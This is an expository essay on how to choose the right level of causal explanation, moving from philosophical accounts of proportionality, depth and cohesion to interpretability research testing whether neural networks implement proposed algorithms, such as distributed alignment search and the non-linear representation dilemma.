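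## The view that the best level is the one that captures what makes a difference

On another view, a high-level model explains a system by keeping the details that an effect depends on and dropping the rest. Such a model is usually short, because most details of a large system make no difference to any one outcome. But on this view its shortness is a by-product, so length may be the wrong way to judge it. If every detail mattered, the best model would include them all.

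### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the standard example in 1992. A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did it peck because the target was scarlet, or because it was red? "Red" seems the better answer, and length can't be the reason, because either way the model has one cause and one effect, with two values each.

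Yablo's reason is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and no more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, restates his definition as two conditions on a cause $C$ and an effect $E$:

- For any less specific description of the cause, if that had been true without $C$, $E$ would not have happened.
- For any more specific description, if $C$ had been true without it, $E$ would still have happened.

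"Red" meets both conditions. The pigeon would have ignored a target that was coloured but not red, and it would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. The second fact is also why "scarlet" fails the condition on less specific descriptions.

Woodward adapts the idea to causal models, which can go wrong by implying a dependence that doesn't exist, which he calls falsity, or by leaving out one that does, which he calls omission. If the scarlet explanation means that any other colour would have prevented the peck, it is false, because crimson would not have. If it means only that *some* other colour would have prevented the peck, it is true but omits what happens with crimson. Omission comes in degrees, so proportionality does too. Woodward's current rule is that we should prefer the model that most fully shows what the effect depends on, among models of the same effect that meet a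 minimal standard for being causal.

This rule is weaker than Yablo's. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock describes a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that holds up to 20 pounds. By Yablo's standard, the cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. But Hitchcock points out that we can just as well give the exact weight and add that any weight above 20 pounds brings the picture down, without leaving anything out. Woodward agrees, and he has dropped an earlier requirement that different values of the cause must go with different values of the effect. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober had found a counterexample to it. If $X=3$ and $X=22$ both produce $Y=6$, that doesn't make it wrong to say that $X=3$ caused $Y=6$.

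The revised rule permits a coarse variable but doesn't require one. Woodward's only objection to a variable that lists every shade of colour separately, together with a rule for which shades prompt a peck, is that it is less economical, which is an objection about simplicity. So when two models are equally complete, brevity is a criterion in its own right, because nothing else in the rule can decide between them.

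Hitchcock even sees a reason to prefer the exact weight, since it also affects the cost of shipping the picture and whether its owner can lift it. If the owner can lift 50 pounds, a model of falling needs two classes of weight, and a model of both falling and lifting needs three: up to 20 pounds, 20 to 50, and above 50. Each shipping charge may add another boundary. How finely a model should divide weight therefore depends on which effects it has to cover. Woodward suggests applying proportionality to whole families of variables rather than to single pairs of cause and effect.

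### Depth and stability

A model may be complete about the cases it covers and still cover very few. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, propose that one explanation is deeper than another if its generalization continues to hold under a wider range of changes. One of their examples is a rule for the height of a particular plant,

$$Y=a_1X_1+a_2X_2+U,$$

where $X_1$ is the amount of water, $X_2$ the amount of fertiliser and $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. The rule explains something, since it gives the effect of a little more water. A theory of the plant's physiology would explain more, because it would still hold in conditions where the straight-line rule breaks down.

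Galileo's law of falling bodies is another shallow generalization. It relates the height of a fall in metres to the time in seconds by $h=4.9\,t^2$. Newton's laws replace the number 4.9 with an expression containing the planet's mass $M$ and radius $R$. For heights much smaller than the radius, and with $G$ as the gravitational constant,

$$h=\frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2.$$

A fall of 20 metres takes about 2.0 seconds on Earth and 3.3 seconds on Mars. Galileo's law gives only the time on Earth, whereas Newton's laws give both times and show what the difference depends on.

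Depth in this sense is a kind of generality, but it concerns what would happen to the *same* object under other conditions, not how many objects the rule fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the difference by joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The combined law applies to more systems than Boyle's law alone, but someone who wants to know what the pressure of a gas depends on learns nothing more from it.

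Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that the range over which an explanation holds should also include every value in some neighbourhood of the actual ones. They construct a version of Galileo's law with extra terms that vanish at a few chosen heights. It gives the right fall time at those heights and the wrong one everywhere between them, so they deny that it explains anything. The four-input circuit passes this test only if 0 and 1 are the only values that count, because its errors on decimal inputs begin right next to an input such as 1, 1, 0, 1.

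*Stability* is the degree to which a generalization continues to hold when conditions that the model doesn't mention change. The link between smoking and lung cancer is fairly stable, for example, because it holds for people with different diets and in different environments. Hitchcock and Woodward think stability matters because if a generalization fails when some background condition changes, the effect depends on something that the model has left out. Galileo's law fails on Mars because it omits the planet's mass and radius. Holding through irrelevant changes, such as a rise in the price of tea in China, doesn't make a generalization explain more, since any true generalization holds through endless changes of that kind.

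This seems to favour as much detail as possible. Franklin-Hall (2014) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that a good description of a system's parts always lets us answer more what-if questions than a description of the whole, because it also covers what would happen if the parts stopped working as usual. By that count, the full description of the thirteen-variable network explains the network better than the circuit does, since it also lets us answer questions about the $K$ units.

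Woodward replies that an explanation has to *display* the dependence, and that it is not enough for an answer to follow in principle. For example, in the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for explaining it.

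The reply works against people who appeal to physics that nobody has worked out. It is weaker when the system is a neural network, because its owner already has the complete low-level model and a computer can print out the steps to any answer. Woodward explicitly allows that someone can display an explanation that no human can follow. To prefer the circuit, we have to add the requirement that a person can answer without running the low-level system. The preference then depends partly on human limits, as the case for short models did.

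### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward also argues for leaving out detail on grounds that don't depend on human limits. The pressure of a thin gas depends on how its molecules move. But once we fix the temperature and volume, the position and speed of each molecule make almost no further difference to the pressure. Woodward calls this *conditional irrelevance*: the details matter on their own, but not given the values of the coarser variables. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to laws and to change over time, and allows for partial cases, where only some low-level details become irrelevant.

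Many coarse variables fail this test. Hitchcock and Woodward note that one is the total water a plant receives over a season. If a gardener pours the whole amount on the last day, the plant will not grow as it would have with the same amount spread over several months. Because the timing matters as well as the total, a better model has a separate variable for each week.

For two low-level states $x$ and $x'$ and an effect $E$, the requirement is that

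$$\text{if }\ \tau(x)=\tau(x'),\ \text{ then }\ \Pr(E\mid \text{set } x)=\Pr(E\mid \text{set } x').$$

In words, if the abstraction map counts two states as the same, then putting the system into either of them must have the same effect. This closely resembles the consistency condition for causal abstraction. Suppose that two low-level interventions $i$ and $j$ count as the same high-level intervention, so that $\omega(i)=\omega(j)$. The condition then gives

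$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(j)})=\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_j)).$$

Both interventions lead to the same high-level result, so the details that distinguish them are irrelevant to everything in the high-level model. Conversely, if every such pair agrees, we can draw up a correct table of high-level interventions and their results, but a neat causal model may not produce that table. Woodward's requirement is looser than the consistency condition because it concerns only chosen effects and may hold only approximately. It doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a coarser variable.

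In the four-input network, the hidden units $H_1$ and $H_2$ have three possible states on 0/1 inputs: $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The output depends on them only through their sum, so setting them to $(1,0)$ rather than $(0,1)$ makes no difference to it. The circuit's gate $B_1$ maps both states to "different".

But conditional irrelevance can't pick out a single level. Suppose the pigeon's trainer has ten cards, each a different shade, and five of them are red. A sorting of the cards into classes passes the test as long as no class contains both a red card and one of another colour. There are 52 ways to divide five cards into classes, so $52\times 52=2{,}704$ sortings pass, from ten classes of one card each to just "red" and "not red". Yablo's version of proportionality selects "red" and "not red", since it permits no distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

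Yablo's version also selects the right level of detail for $H_1$ and $H_2$, because $B_1$ captures the only distinction among their three states that affects the answer. But if we treat the network's four inputs as a single cause with sixteen values, Yablo's version selects the even-number rule, which hides the mechanism. We can therefore use proportionality to decide how finely to divide the states of a group of variables we have already chosen, but not to choose the groups or the intermediate steps to include.

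### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality doesn't even pick out the right level of detail. Her target is Woodward's earlier rule, which required accurate information about when each state of the effect would occur, and required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets both requirements, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The rule therefore gives no reason to prefer "red or not red" to this variable.

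The trick works for any event we want to explain. We describe the actual cause in as much detail as we like and contrast it with one equally detailed alternative that would have prevented the event. The resulting variable satisfies the earlier rule at however low a level we choose.

The obvious repair is to require that the cause variable cover all the possibilities. "Red or not red" is then better than "scarlet or cyan", which omits crimson, green and every other colour. But Franklin-Hall argues that this requirement goes too far. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or applied an electric current to part of its brain. A variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or current" and "none of these" covers more possibilities than "red or not red" and matches pecking just as exactly. By this requirement, it should therefore give the better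 explanation, although it leaves open which of these happened.

The same problem arises in ecology. When rabbits become scarce after a rise in the number of foxes, ecologists cite the foxes. No scientist explains the scarcity the way the repaired rule requires, by saying that there was a rise in the number of foxes, or a flood, or hunting, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

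Requiring stability as well does not lead us back to a more specific explanation. The long list is at first less stable than "red" because it depends on more background conditions. A red target works only if there is enough light, while food may work only if its smell can reach the pigeon. But Franklin-Hall shows that we can write those conditions into the cause: "a red target in good light, or food with enough moving air, or …". The new variable matches the effect, covers every possibility and can't fail when the background changes, because it already includes every background condition. This is the best possible explanation by all three standards, yet it has almost no content, since it amounts to "one of the circumstances in which the pigeon would peck".

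### Which replies work

Under Woodward's revised rule, a model is better the more fully it shows what the effect depends on. The scarlet-or-cyan variable does poorly by this rule because it omits the other colours.

The long list of causes is a harder case. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that covering more possibilities isn't valuable in itself. On the interventionist account that Woodward defends, the goal of explaining an event is to identify interventions that would have changed it. "Red or not red" gives us all the information about such interventions that "scarlet or cyan" does, and more. But the list leaves out some of the information that "red or not red" gives. It implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had removed the red target and also made sure that there was no food and no tickling, but not that changing the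 colour alone would have been enough to stop the pecking.

The table shows how the models differ when applied to the same three cases. The pigeon would in fact have pecked in the first and last cases but not in the middle one.

| Cause in the model | The target is crimson | The target is green, all else the same | The target is green and someone tickles the pigeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet or cyan | No answer | No answer | No answer |
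| Scarlet or not | Wrong | Right | No answer |
| Red or not | Right | Right | No answer |
| One variable for red, food or tickling | Right | No answer | Right |
| Three variables for red, food and tickling | Right | Right | Right |

Blanchard traces this to a difference between alternatives and independent factors. Crimson and scarlet are alternatives, since a target can't be both all over. Tickling is independent of colour, since the pigeon can be tickled or not whatever the target's colour. Merging independent factors into one value loses a way of changing the outcome, but merging alternatives doesn't.

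This shows only that the list isn't better than "red". To show that it is worse, Blanchard adds a principle of specificity. If an explanation lists several independent factors, and intervening on only one of them would have changed the outcome, an explanation that cites that factor alone is better. The list suggests that preventing a tickle might have stopped the pigeon, although there was no tickle to prevent. Similarly, "Suzy threw a rock at more than 3 metres per second" explains a broken window better than "Suzy threw such a rock or a bomb went off". It is also a better explanation than the exact speed of 3.8 metres per second, because any speed above 3 would have broken the window. The principle also applies to Franklin-Hall's longer list, which includes the background conditions, because only the entry about a red target in good light describes something that anyone could have changed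 to prevent the peck.

This reply works for explanations of single events. But Blanchard says that a list of all the causes may be a perfectly good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. A high-level model of a neural network is meant to answer general questions, so it needs a different defence. Blanchard reports one from Woodward. Unlike a model that merges red, food and tickling into one variable, a model that keeps them separate shows that blindfolding the pigeon would stop it responding to red targets, but that food and tickling could still make it peck.

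Franklin-Hall anticipates the move to several variables and objects that if we consider models with several causes, we can also consider still more detailed ones, which will answer more questions. This is the same difficulty that arose for depth, and the need for a person to be able to use the model limits it.

Even if we accept both replies, we still need a way to tell good mergers from bad ones. Most causal abstractions merge factors that are independent in Blanchard's sense. Each voter in the election could have voted differently whatever the others did, and an experimenter can set $H_1$ and $H_2$ separately. If we forbade every such merger, we would lose temperature, vote totals and the circuit. Conditional irrelevance doesn't separate the good mergers from the bad ones either, because the merged pigeon variable satisfies it. Given that at least one of the three causes is present, it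 makes no difference to the pecking which one it is. Whether a merger is good depends on which interventions someone wants to ask about. A campaign that can only choose between advertisements loses nothing when the model merges voters, but a trainer who may blindfold the pigeon needs colour as a separate variable.

Franklin-Hall mentions two other possible solutions. The first is to allow only "natural" variables, those that match real divisions in the world. She is wary of this because in practice we would identify the natural variables by looking to the sciences whose choices we wanted to explain. The second is to appeal to human interests or practices, for instance by preferring variables that people can actually manipulate.

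### Removing detail until the explanation fails

In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens offers an alternative to starting with what-if questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one starts with a detailed set of true statements about the physical causes of an event. Together they must logically imply that the event happened, and the steps of the derivation must follow the actual causal process. One then deletes or weakens statements until any further cut or weakening would leave a set that no longer implies the event. The remaining statements are the explanation.

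An explanation of why a window broke might at first include the exact shape, path and speed of the rock. These details affect where the cracks run but not whether the glass breaks. Removing them leaves something like "a heavy enough object hit the window hard enough."

The procedure faces the same danger as proportionality. "A rock hit the window or a sonic boom shook it" is weaker than "a rock hit the window", but either event still leads to a broken window. Strevens blocks such combinations with a requirement of *cohesion*. The different physical processes that could make a statement true must lie next to one another in a space that fundamental physics provides. Slightly different rock throws are close together in this space, but a rock throw and a sonic boom are far apart.

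Cohesion gives the right answer for the window, but it is vague and sometimes too strict. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Strevens asks for the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy without saying how to measure them or weigh them against each other. The requirement also counts against some respected explanations, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations, a pair of equations that ecologists use for many kinds of predator and prey. Lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies have little in common physically, so the equations fail the test of cohesion. Strevens replies that ecologists can take the underlying mechanism for granted and explain the rest, but he accepts that such an explanation is not very deep on its own. Angela Potochnik objects that the scientists who use the equations don't see them as defective.

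A comparable test on the four-input network would reject the circuit. The gate $B_1$ groups the hidden-unit states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ together as "different". If the inputs can vary continuously, the only path between these states through reachable values passes through $(0,0)$, which counts as "same". The two states are therefore not neighbours, yet the circuit is a good explanation because it groups them. Strevens defines neighbours by physics, not activation values, so this is only an analogy, but it illustrates why similarity between low-level states is a poor guide to whether they play the same role. Blanchard's principle rules out "a rock or a bomb" without measuring similarity, and is the better answer to the problem of lists.

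### A number for the best level

None of these accounts gives a score we could compute to compare two levels. Gebharter (2023) sets out to measure proportionality in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, and treats a generalization as having more explanatory power if we can use it to answer a wider range of what-if questions. In the best-known numerical proposal, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues used a quantity called *effective information* in 2013 to argue that a coarse model can capture more about causes than a detailed one.

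To calculate it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and records what state comes next. If $p_i$ is the distribution of next states after setting state $i$, and $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, then

$$\mathrm{EI}=H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

The first term measures how uncertain someone would be about the next state if they didn't know which state the experimenter set. The second measures how uncertain they would be, on average, if they did know. The difference is how much knowing the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect, on average.

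Take a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, with probability $1/7$ each. The eighth state always leads back to itself. If the experimenter sets all eight equally often, all eight next states are equally likely, so the first term is $\log_2 8=3$ bits. After one of the seven mixing states, the remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 7\approx 2.81$ bits, and after the eighth it is zero. The average is $\tfrac78\times 2.81\approx 2.46$ bits, which leaves

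$$\mathrm{EI}_{\text{low}}\approx 3-2.46=0.54\ \text{bits}.$$

We can group the seven mixing states into one state, $A$, and call the remaining state $B$. Each state always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets the two states equally often, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so $\mathrm{EI}_{\text{high}}=1$ bit. By this measure, the two-state model is almost twice as informative as the system it summarises. Hoel calls this *causal emergence*.

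The grouping is a good one. If the system is in $A$, which of the seven states it occupies makes no difference to the next step, so the grouping passes the test of conditional irrelevance. It is also the coarsest grouping that distinguishes the two kinds of behaviour.

But the gain from 0.54 to 1 comes entirely from how the calculation weights the interventions. Setting all eight low-level states equally often puts the system into $A$ seven times out of eight. Setting the two high-level states equally often puts it into $A$ only half the time. Suppose that we use the same weights at both levels, and that the experimenter chooses $B$ with probability $b$. Then both levels give

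$$-b\log_2 b-(1-b)\log_2(1-b)\ \text{bits}.$$

With $b=1/8$ this is 0.54 at both levels, and with $b=1/2$ it is 1 at both. More generally, grouping states can never increase the information that a cause carries about its effect if the weights stay the same. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised a version of this objection in 2022, arguing that the equal weighting is not part of the system under study.

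Hoel argued in 2017 that choosing a level also means choosing a set of interventions, so it is legitimate to use different weights at different levels. That is reasonable for someone who cares equally about the effects of $A$ and $B$, since setting each of the eight low-level states equally often would devote seven of every eight experiments to $A$. For that person, 1 bit is a fair score for how useful the two-state model is. But the score doesn't show that the two-state model contains causal information missing from the eight-state model, since the same person could also reach 1 bit with the eight-state model by setting the eighth state half the time.

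Hoel's revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), starts from how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects, and then calculates what each level adds to the levels below it instead of looking for a single best level. Sufficiency for a single cause needs no weights. Each of the seven mixing states leads to any particular successor with probability only $1/7$, while $A$ leads to $A$ with certainty. But an average over several causes does need weights, and certainty alone is easy to achieve. If we merged all eight states into one, the model would predict its next state perfectly, but we could not use it to answer any questions about what would happen if things were different.

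## The view that the translation between the levels must be simple or natural

On another view, a causal abstraction is useful only if its abstraction map is simple too, or only if the map picks out variables that are natural for the system. Length and proportionality both concern the high-level model, and neither limits the map. If any map is allowed, someone can build the right answers into it, and a short model with exactly the right amount of detail will then fit a system that works in a completely different way.

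### A rock that computes

Philosophers met this problem long before anyone looked for algorithms in neural networks. In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system carries out a computation when its states can be mapped to the states of a computational model so that each step in the system matches a step in the model. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this kind of requirement is far too weak. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss these as *triviality arguments*. If they are sound, almost any object performs almost any computation on Putnam's 1967 account.

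The circuit of three "same or different" gates illustrates how such an argument works. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit runs in three stages: the inputs arrive, the first two gates give 1 and 0, and the last gate gives 0, which means "no". If a rock warms in the sun from 15.0 to 15.1 to 15.2 degrees, a map can send each temperature to one stage of the run, in order, so that every change in the rock matches a step of the circuit. But whoever wrote the map had to run the circuit first, and the rock contributed only three different states.

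David Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter account. Each component of a computation's state has to correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test. If the input had been 1, 0, 0, 1, the circuit would have output "yes", but the rock would have behaved the same. Nor does any part of the rock correspond to the first gate, so nobody can change that gate's result while leaving the second gate alone.

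Constructive abstraction is a more precise version of the same requirements. It assigns each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables and compares the two levels under intervention. This excludes the rock, but the problem returns because researchers who study trained networks have had to relax the requirement of separate groups.

### Why researchers recode a network first

Training tends to spread each piece of information over many units, and each unit carries parts of several pieces. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe how an earlier team, which included Geiger and Icard, searched a network trained on the "same relation" task for groups of units that matched the circuit's gates, and found none. The team succeeded after rotating the space of activation values in a hidden layer.

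Two units are enough to show why a rotation helps. Suppose a network has worked out two quantities $p$ and $q$, but its units hold the mixtures

$$u=\frac{p-q}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}.$$

Neither unit alone gives the value of $p$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, we get both quantities back, since $p=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $q=(v-u)/\sqrt2$. To change $p$ from 1 to 0 while $q$ stays at 1, an experimenter rotates the axes, changes $p$ and rotates them back. The units $(u,v)$ go from $(0,\,1.41)$ to $(-0.71,\,0.71)$, so both units change although only $p$ did.

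A reversible recoding, such as a rotation, is a translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the term *abstraction-under-translation* for a translation followed by a constructive abstraction, and they define it relative to a class of permitted translations. Permitting rotations is fairly harmless, but there is dispute about which other translations to permit.

### A second circuit

To show what can go wrong, Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a second circuit for the same task. Write $a\leftrightarrow b$ for a "same or different" gate with inputs $a$ and $b$. The original circuit is

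$$B_1=A_1\leftrightarrow A_2,\qquad B_2=A_3\leftrightarrow A_4,\qquad C=B_1\leftrightarrow B_2.$$

The second circuit has the same inputs and outputs but different steps in between:

$$D_1=A_1\leftrightarrow A_2,\qquad D_2=(A_1\leftrightarrow A_2)\leftrightarrow(A_3\leftrightarrow A_4),\qquad C=D_2.$$

Here $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and $C$ copies it. $D_1$ compares inputs 1 and 2, but nothing depends on the result. No variable holds the comparison of inputs 3 and 4.

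The short translation $B_1=D_1$, $B_2=D_1\leftrightarrow D_2$ turns the second circuit into the original. It is reversible, because $D_2=B_1\leftrightarrow B_2$, and it matches the two circuits on every ordinary run.

Interventions are more awkward to translate. Setting $B_1$ to 1 in the original circuit corresponds to holding $D_1$ at 1 in the second circuit and replacing the function for $D_2$ with $A_3\leftrightarrow A_4$. Setting $B_1$ to 0 corresponds to holding $D_1$ at 0 and making $D_2$ equal to 1 when inputs 3 and 4 *differ*. (Any copy of the paper that uses $A_3\leftrightarrow A_4$ here has an error.) If $B_2$ has already been set, $D_2$ becomes a constant instead.

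The table shows what happens on the input 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Circuit | Intervention | Values in between | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | $B_1,B_2=1,0$ | 0 |
| Original | Set $B_1$ to 0 | $B_1,B_2=0,0$ | 1 |
| Second | None | $D_1,D_2=1,0$ | 0 |
| Second | Set $D_1$ to 0 | $D_1,D_2=0,0$ | 0 |
| Second | Set $D_1$ to 0 and replace the function for $D_2$ | $D_1,D_2=0,1$ | 1 |

Setting $D_1$ alone has no effect on the answer. To get the result that the original circuit predicts, the experimenter has to work out $0\leftrightarrow 0=1$ and set $D_2$ to 1, which the second circuit then copies to the output. But the original circuit's last gate is what computes $B_1\leftrightarrow B_2$, so that computation now happens in the translation instead of in the system.

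Many people would deny that the second circuit really runs the original algorithm, and Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this intuition. The translation uses only one gate, so its length doesn't explain the intuition. The strangeness of the matching interventions seems to explain it, which means a map can be simple without being natural. There is also a practical difference, because if a fault flipped $D_1$, the answer would stay the same, but someone who relied on the original circuit would expect it to change.

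### Any algorithm in any network

The same trick works on a much larger scale. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts and digital images can.
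- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to have one unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare unit in every layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The interventions covered are swaps of internal values, including values that result from earlier swaps.

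The proof constructs a translation layer by layer. In each layer, it gives every state that can occur its own label and encodes that label in every new variable. This is possible because the states can be listed, while a single real number can take uncountably many values. Each new variable then identifies the whole state, and the abstraction map can compute any high-level variable by running the algorithm.

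A swap puts the source's label into one variable and leaves the base's label in the others. An ordinary run never produces such a mixture, so the translation can still assign it to any unused state of the layer. For each mixture, one works out the algorithm's answer and picks an unused state from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough unused states, because swaps produce only countably many mixtures, while uncountably many states lead to each answer, since small changes to a state that clearly leads to an answer don't alter the answer.

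The wrong circuit from the four-input example, which compares input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4, scored 50 per cent on swaps. It can score 100 per cent if the network has a layer with a different state for each of the sixteen combinations of inputs. In sixteen of the 256 swaps, the base and the source are the same combination, so nothing changes. The translation can assign each of the other 240 swaps to a state that gives the answer the wrong circuit predicts.

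The thirteen-variable network is an exception because it breaks the second assumption. Its first hidden layer is in the same state for 0, 0, 0, 0 as for 0, 0, 1, 1, but the first gate of the wrong circuit gives 1 for one of these inputs and 0 for the other, so no translation can recover the gate's value from that layer. The two hidden states determine what the wrong circuit would output in only 16 of the 256 swaps. In the other 240, the best possible guess is right half the time. The wrong circuit can therefore match at most $16+120=136$ swaps, or 53 per cent, however complicated the translation is.

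Larger networks may lack this protection. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. They also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the networks behind modern language models) with random weights keep all inputs distinct with probability 1.

### What happens when researchers look for such maps

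Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They compared three kinds of translation. The identity map leaves the units as they are. A linear map rotates or reflects the space of activation values. A non-linear map is itself a neural network that can run backwards, and it becomes more powerful with more or wider layers.

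They searched for good translations with distributed alignment search, the method that had found the rotation for the "same relation" task. A program makes many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the translation to reduce the disagreements. Because the translation is trained to match the algorithm's predictions, a powerful translation may learn the algorithm from them. The scores below are interchange intervention accuracies on swaps that the program had not used to adjust the translation.

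For the "same relation" task, each of the four objects was a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and an ordinary accuracy above 99 per cent. With linear maps, the original circuit fitted the early layers well but the third much less well. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The conclusion that the network makes its comparisons early on would therefore depend on the choice of map.

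They then repeated the search on an untrained network with random weights. The most powerful translations still scored more than 80 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. As training went on, simpler translations gradually caught up.

The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana", the indirect object. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The algorithm uses this order to choose the answer.

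Only the two larger models learned this task, but Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all the models. With random weights, the alignment score was 100 per cent at every size. For the two smallest models, it was lower after full training than before, possibly because training had made their hidden states harder to tell apart.

For the largest model, a high score required a less complex map after training than before. The model began to get the task right at about training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. A map with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance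 on the task.

A model with random weights can't do the task, so its score of 100 per cent measures what the model and the translation can do together. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already gives the right answers. If researchers permit only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores in another way, but if they permit any map, they can learn almost nothing from a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

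### Were the maps hard to learn?

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe these experiments differently. They write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions the theorem guarantees, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them.

They don't name an experiment, but their description fits a third algorithm for the "same relation" task, which copies the first object into an internal variable and does everything else in a single step. All three kinds of translation scored about 50 per cent on it, no better than guessing. Scores were nearly perfect for the circuit with both comparisons, for a version that makes only the left comparison as a separate step, and for the language task. Both descriptions are therefore accurate, because they concern different algorithms.

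To investigate the failure, Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on 1.28 million swaps. It scored no more than 55 per cent even on those swaps, but over 99 per cent when they trained and tested it on the same 1,000 swaps. The translation could evidently memorise a small set of swaps but was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

Measurements of the hidden states suggest why that function is so complicated. Among pairs of inputs with the same results on both comparisons, the smallest distance shrank by a factor of about 260, from 0.085 at the input to 0.00033 in the third layer. Among pairs with different results, it shrank by a factor of only about 11, from 0.16 to 0.015. The trained network still keeps the inputs distinct, but it moves them closer together when they differ only in details it doesn't need. An algorithm that needs the exact first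 object has to recover one of those details.

A translation that is hard to learn is therefore some evidence that the model doesn't implement the algorithm. The test isn't reliable, though, because on the language task, the search also found a translation in models with random weights, which hadn't learned the task.

### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Limiting translations would still leave many explanations to choose from. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logic gates and counted the explanations that passed the usual tests. They used no recoding, so each variable of an explanation had to match the activations of particular units.

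Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. One way to explain it is to start from an algorithm and look for units that match its steps. At the permitted depth, 56 formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues tested two of these as algorithms and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including at least one for each algorithm.

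The researchers also started from the network. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR by themselves. They then looked for ways to read every remaining unit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 per sub-network, or 45,543 in total. They repeated both searches on networks with hidden layers of different sizes.

| Network | Explanations found from an algorithm | Explanations found from a sub-network |
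|---|---|---|
| The XOR example | 159 | 45,543 |
| Hidden layers of 2 units (median) | 8 | 38 |
| Hidden layers of 5 units (median) | 3,700 | 910,000 |

The medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a sub-network. The true counts for sub-networks are higher, because the search in this series covered only sub-networks that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. The counts fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four gates. Networks with less spare capacity seem to allow fewer competing explanations.

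Such a count is impossible for large networks, so Méloux and colleagues counted the sub-networks in only part of a bigger network. They trained the network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which have three units each. These layers contained 3,209 sub-networks that each did the same job as the layers as a whole. If the earlier layers contain even one working sub-network, the full network has at least 3,209.

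These numbers make the explanations seem more incompatible than they are. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But two sub-networks can both be capable of computing XOR when the rest of the network is deleted. Explanations that describe these capabilities conflict only if each includes the further claim that its sub-network is the one the intact network relies on, and the deletion test doesn't check that. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, since they passed a test on the intact network.

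Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity could single out one explanation. Choosing the sparsest would sometimes mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one extra unit, and in their experiments sparsity still left more than one candidate. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is to predict and control the system, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

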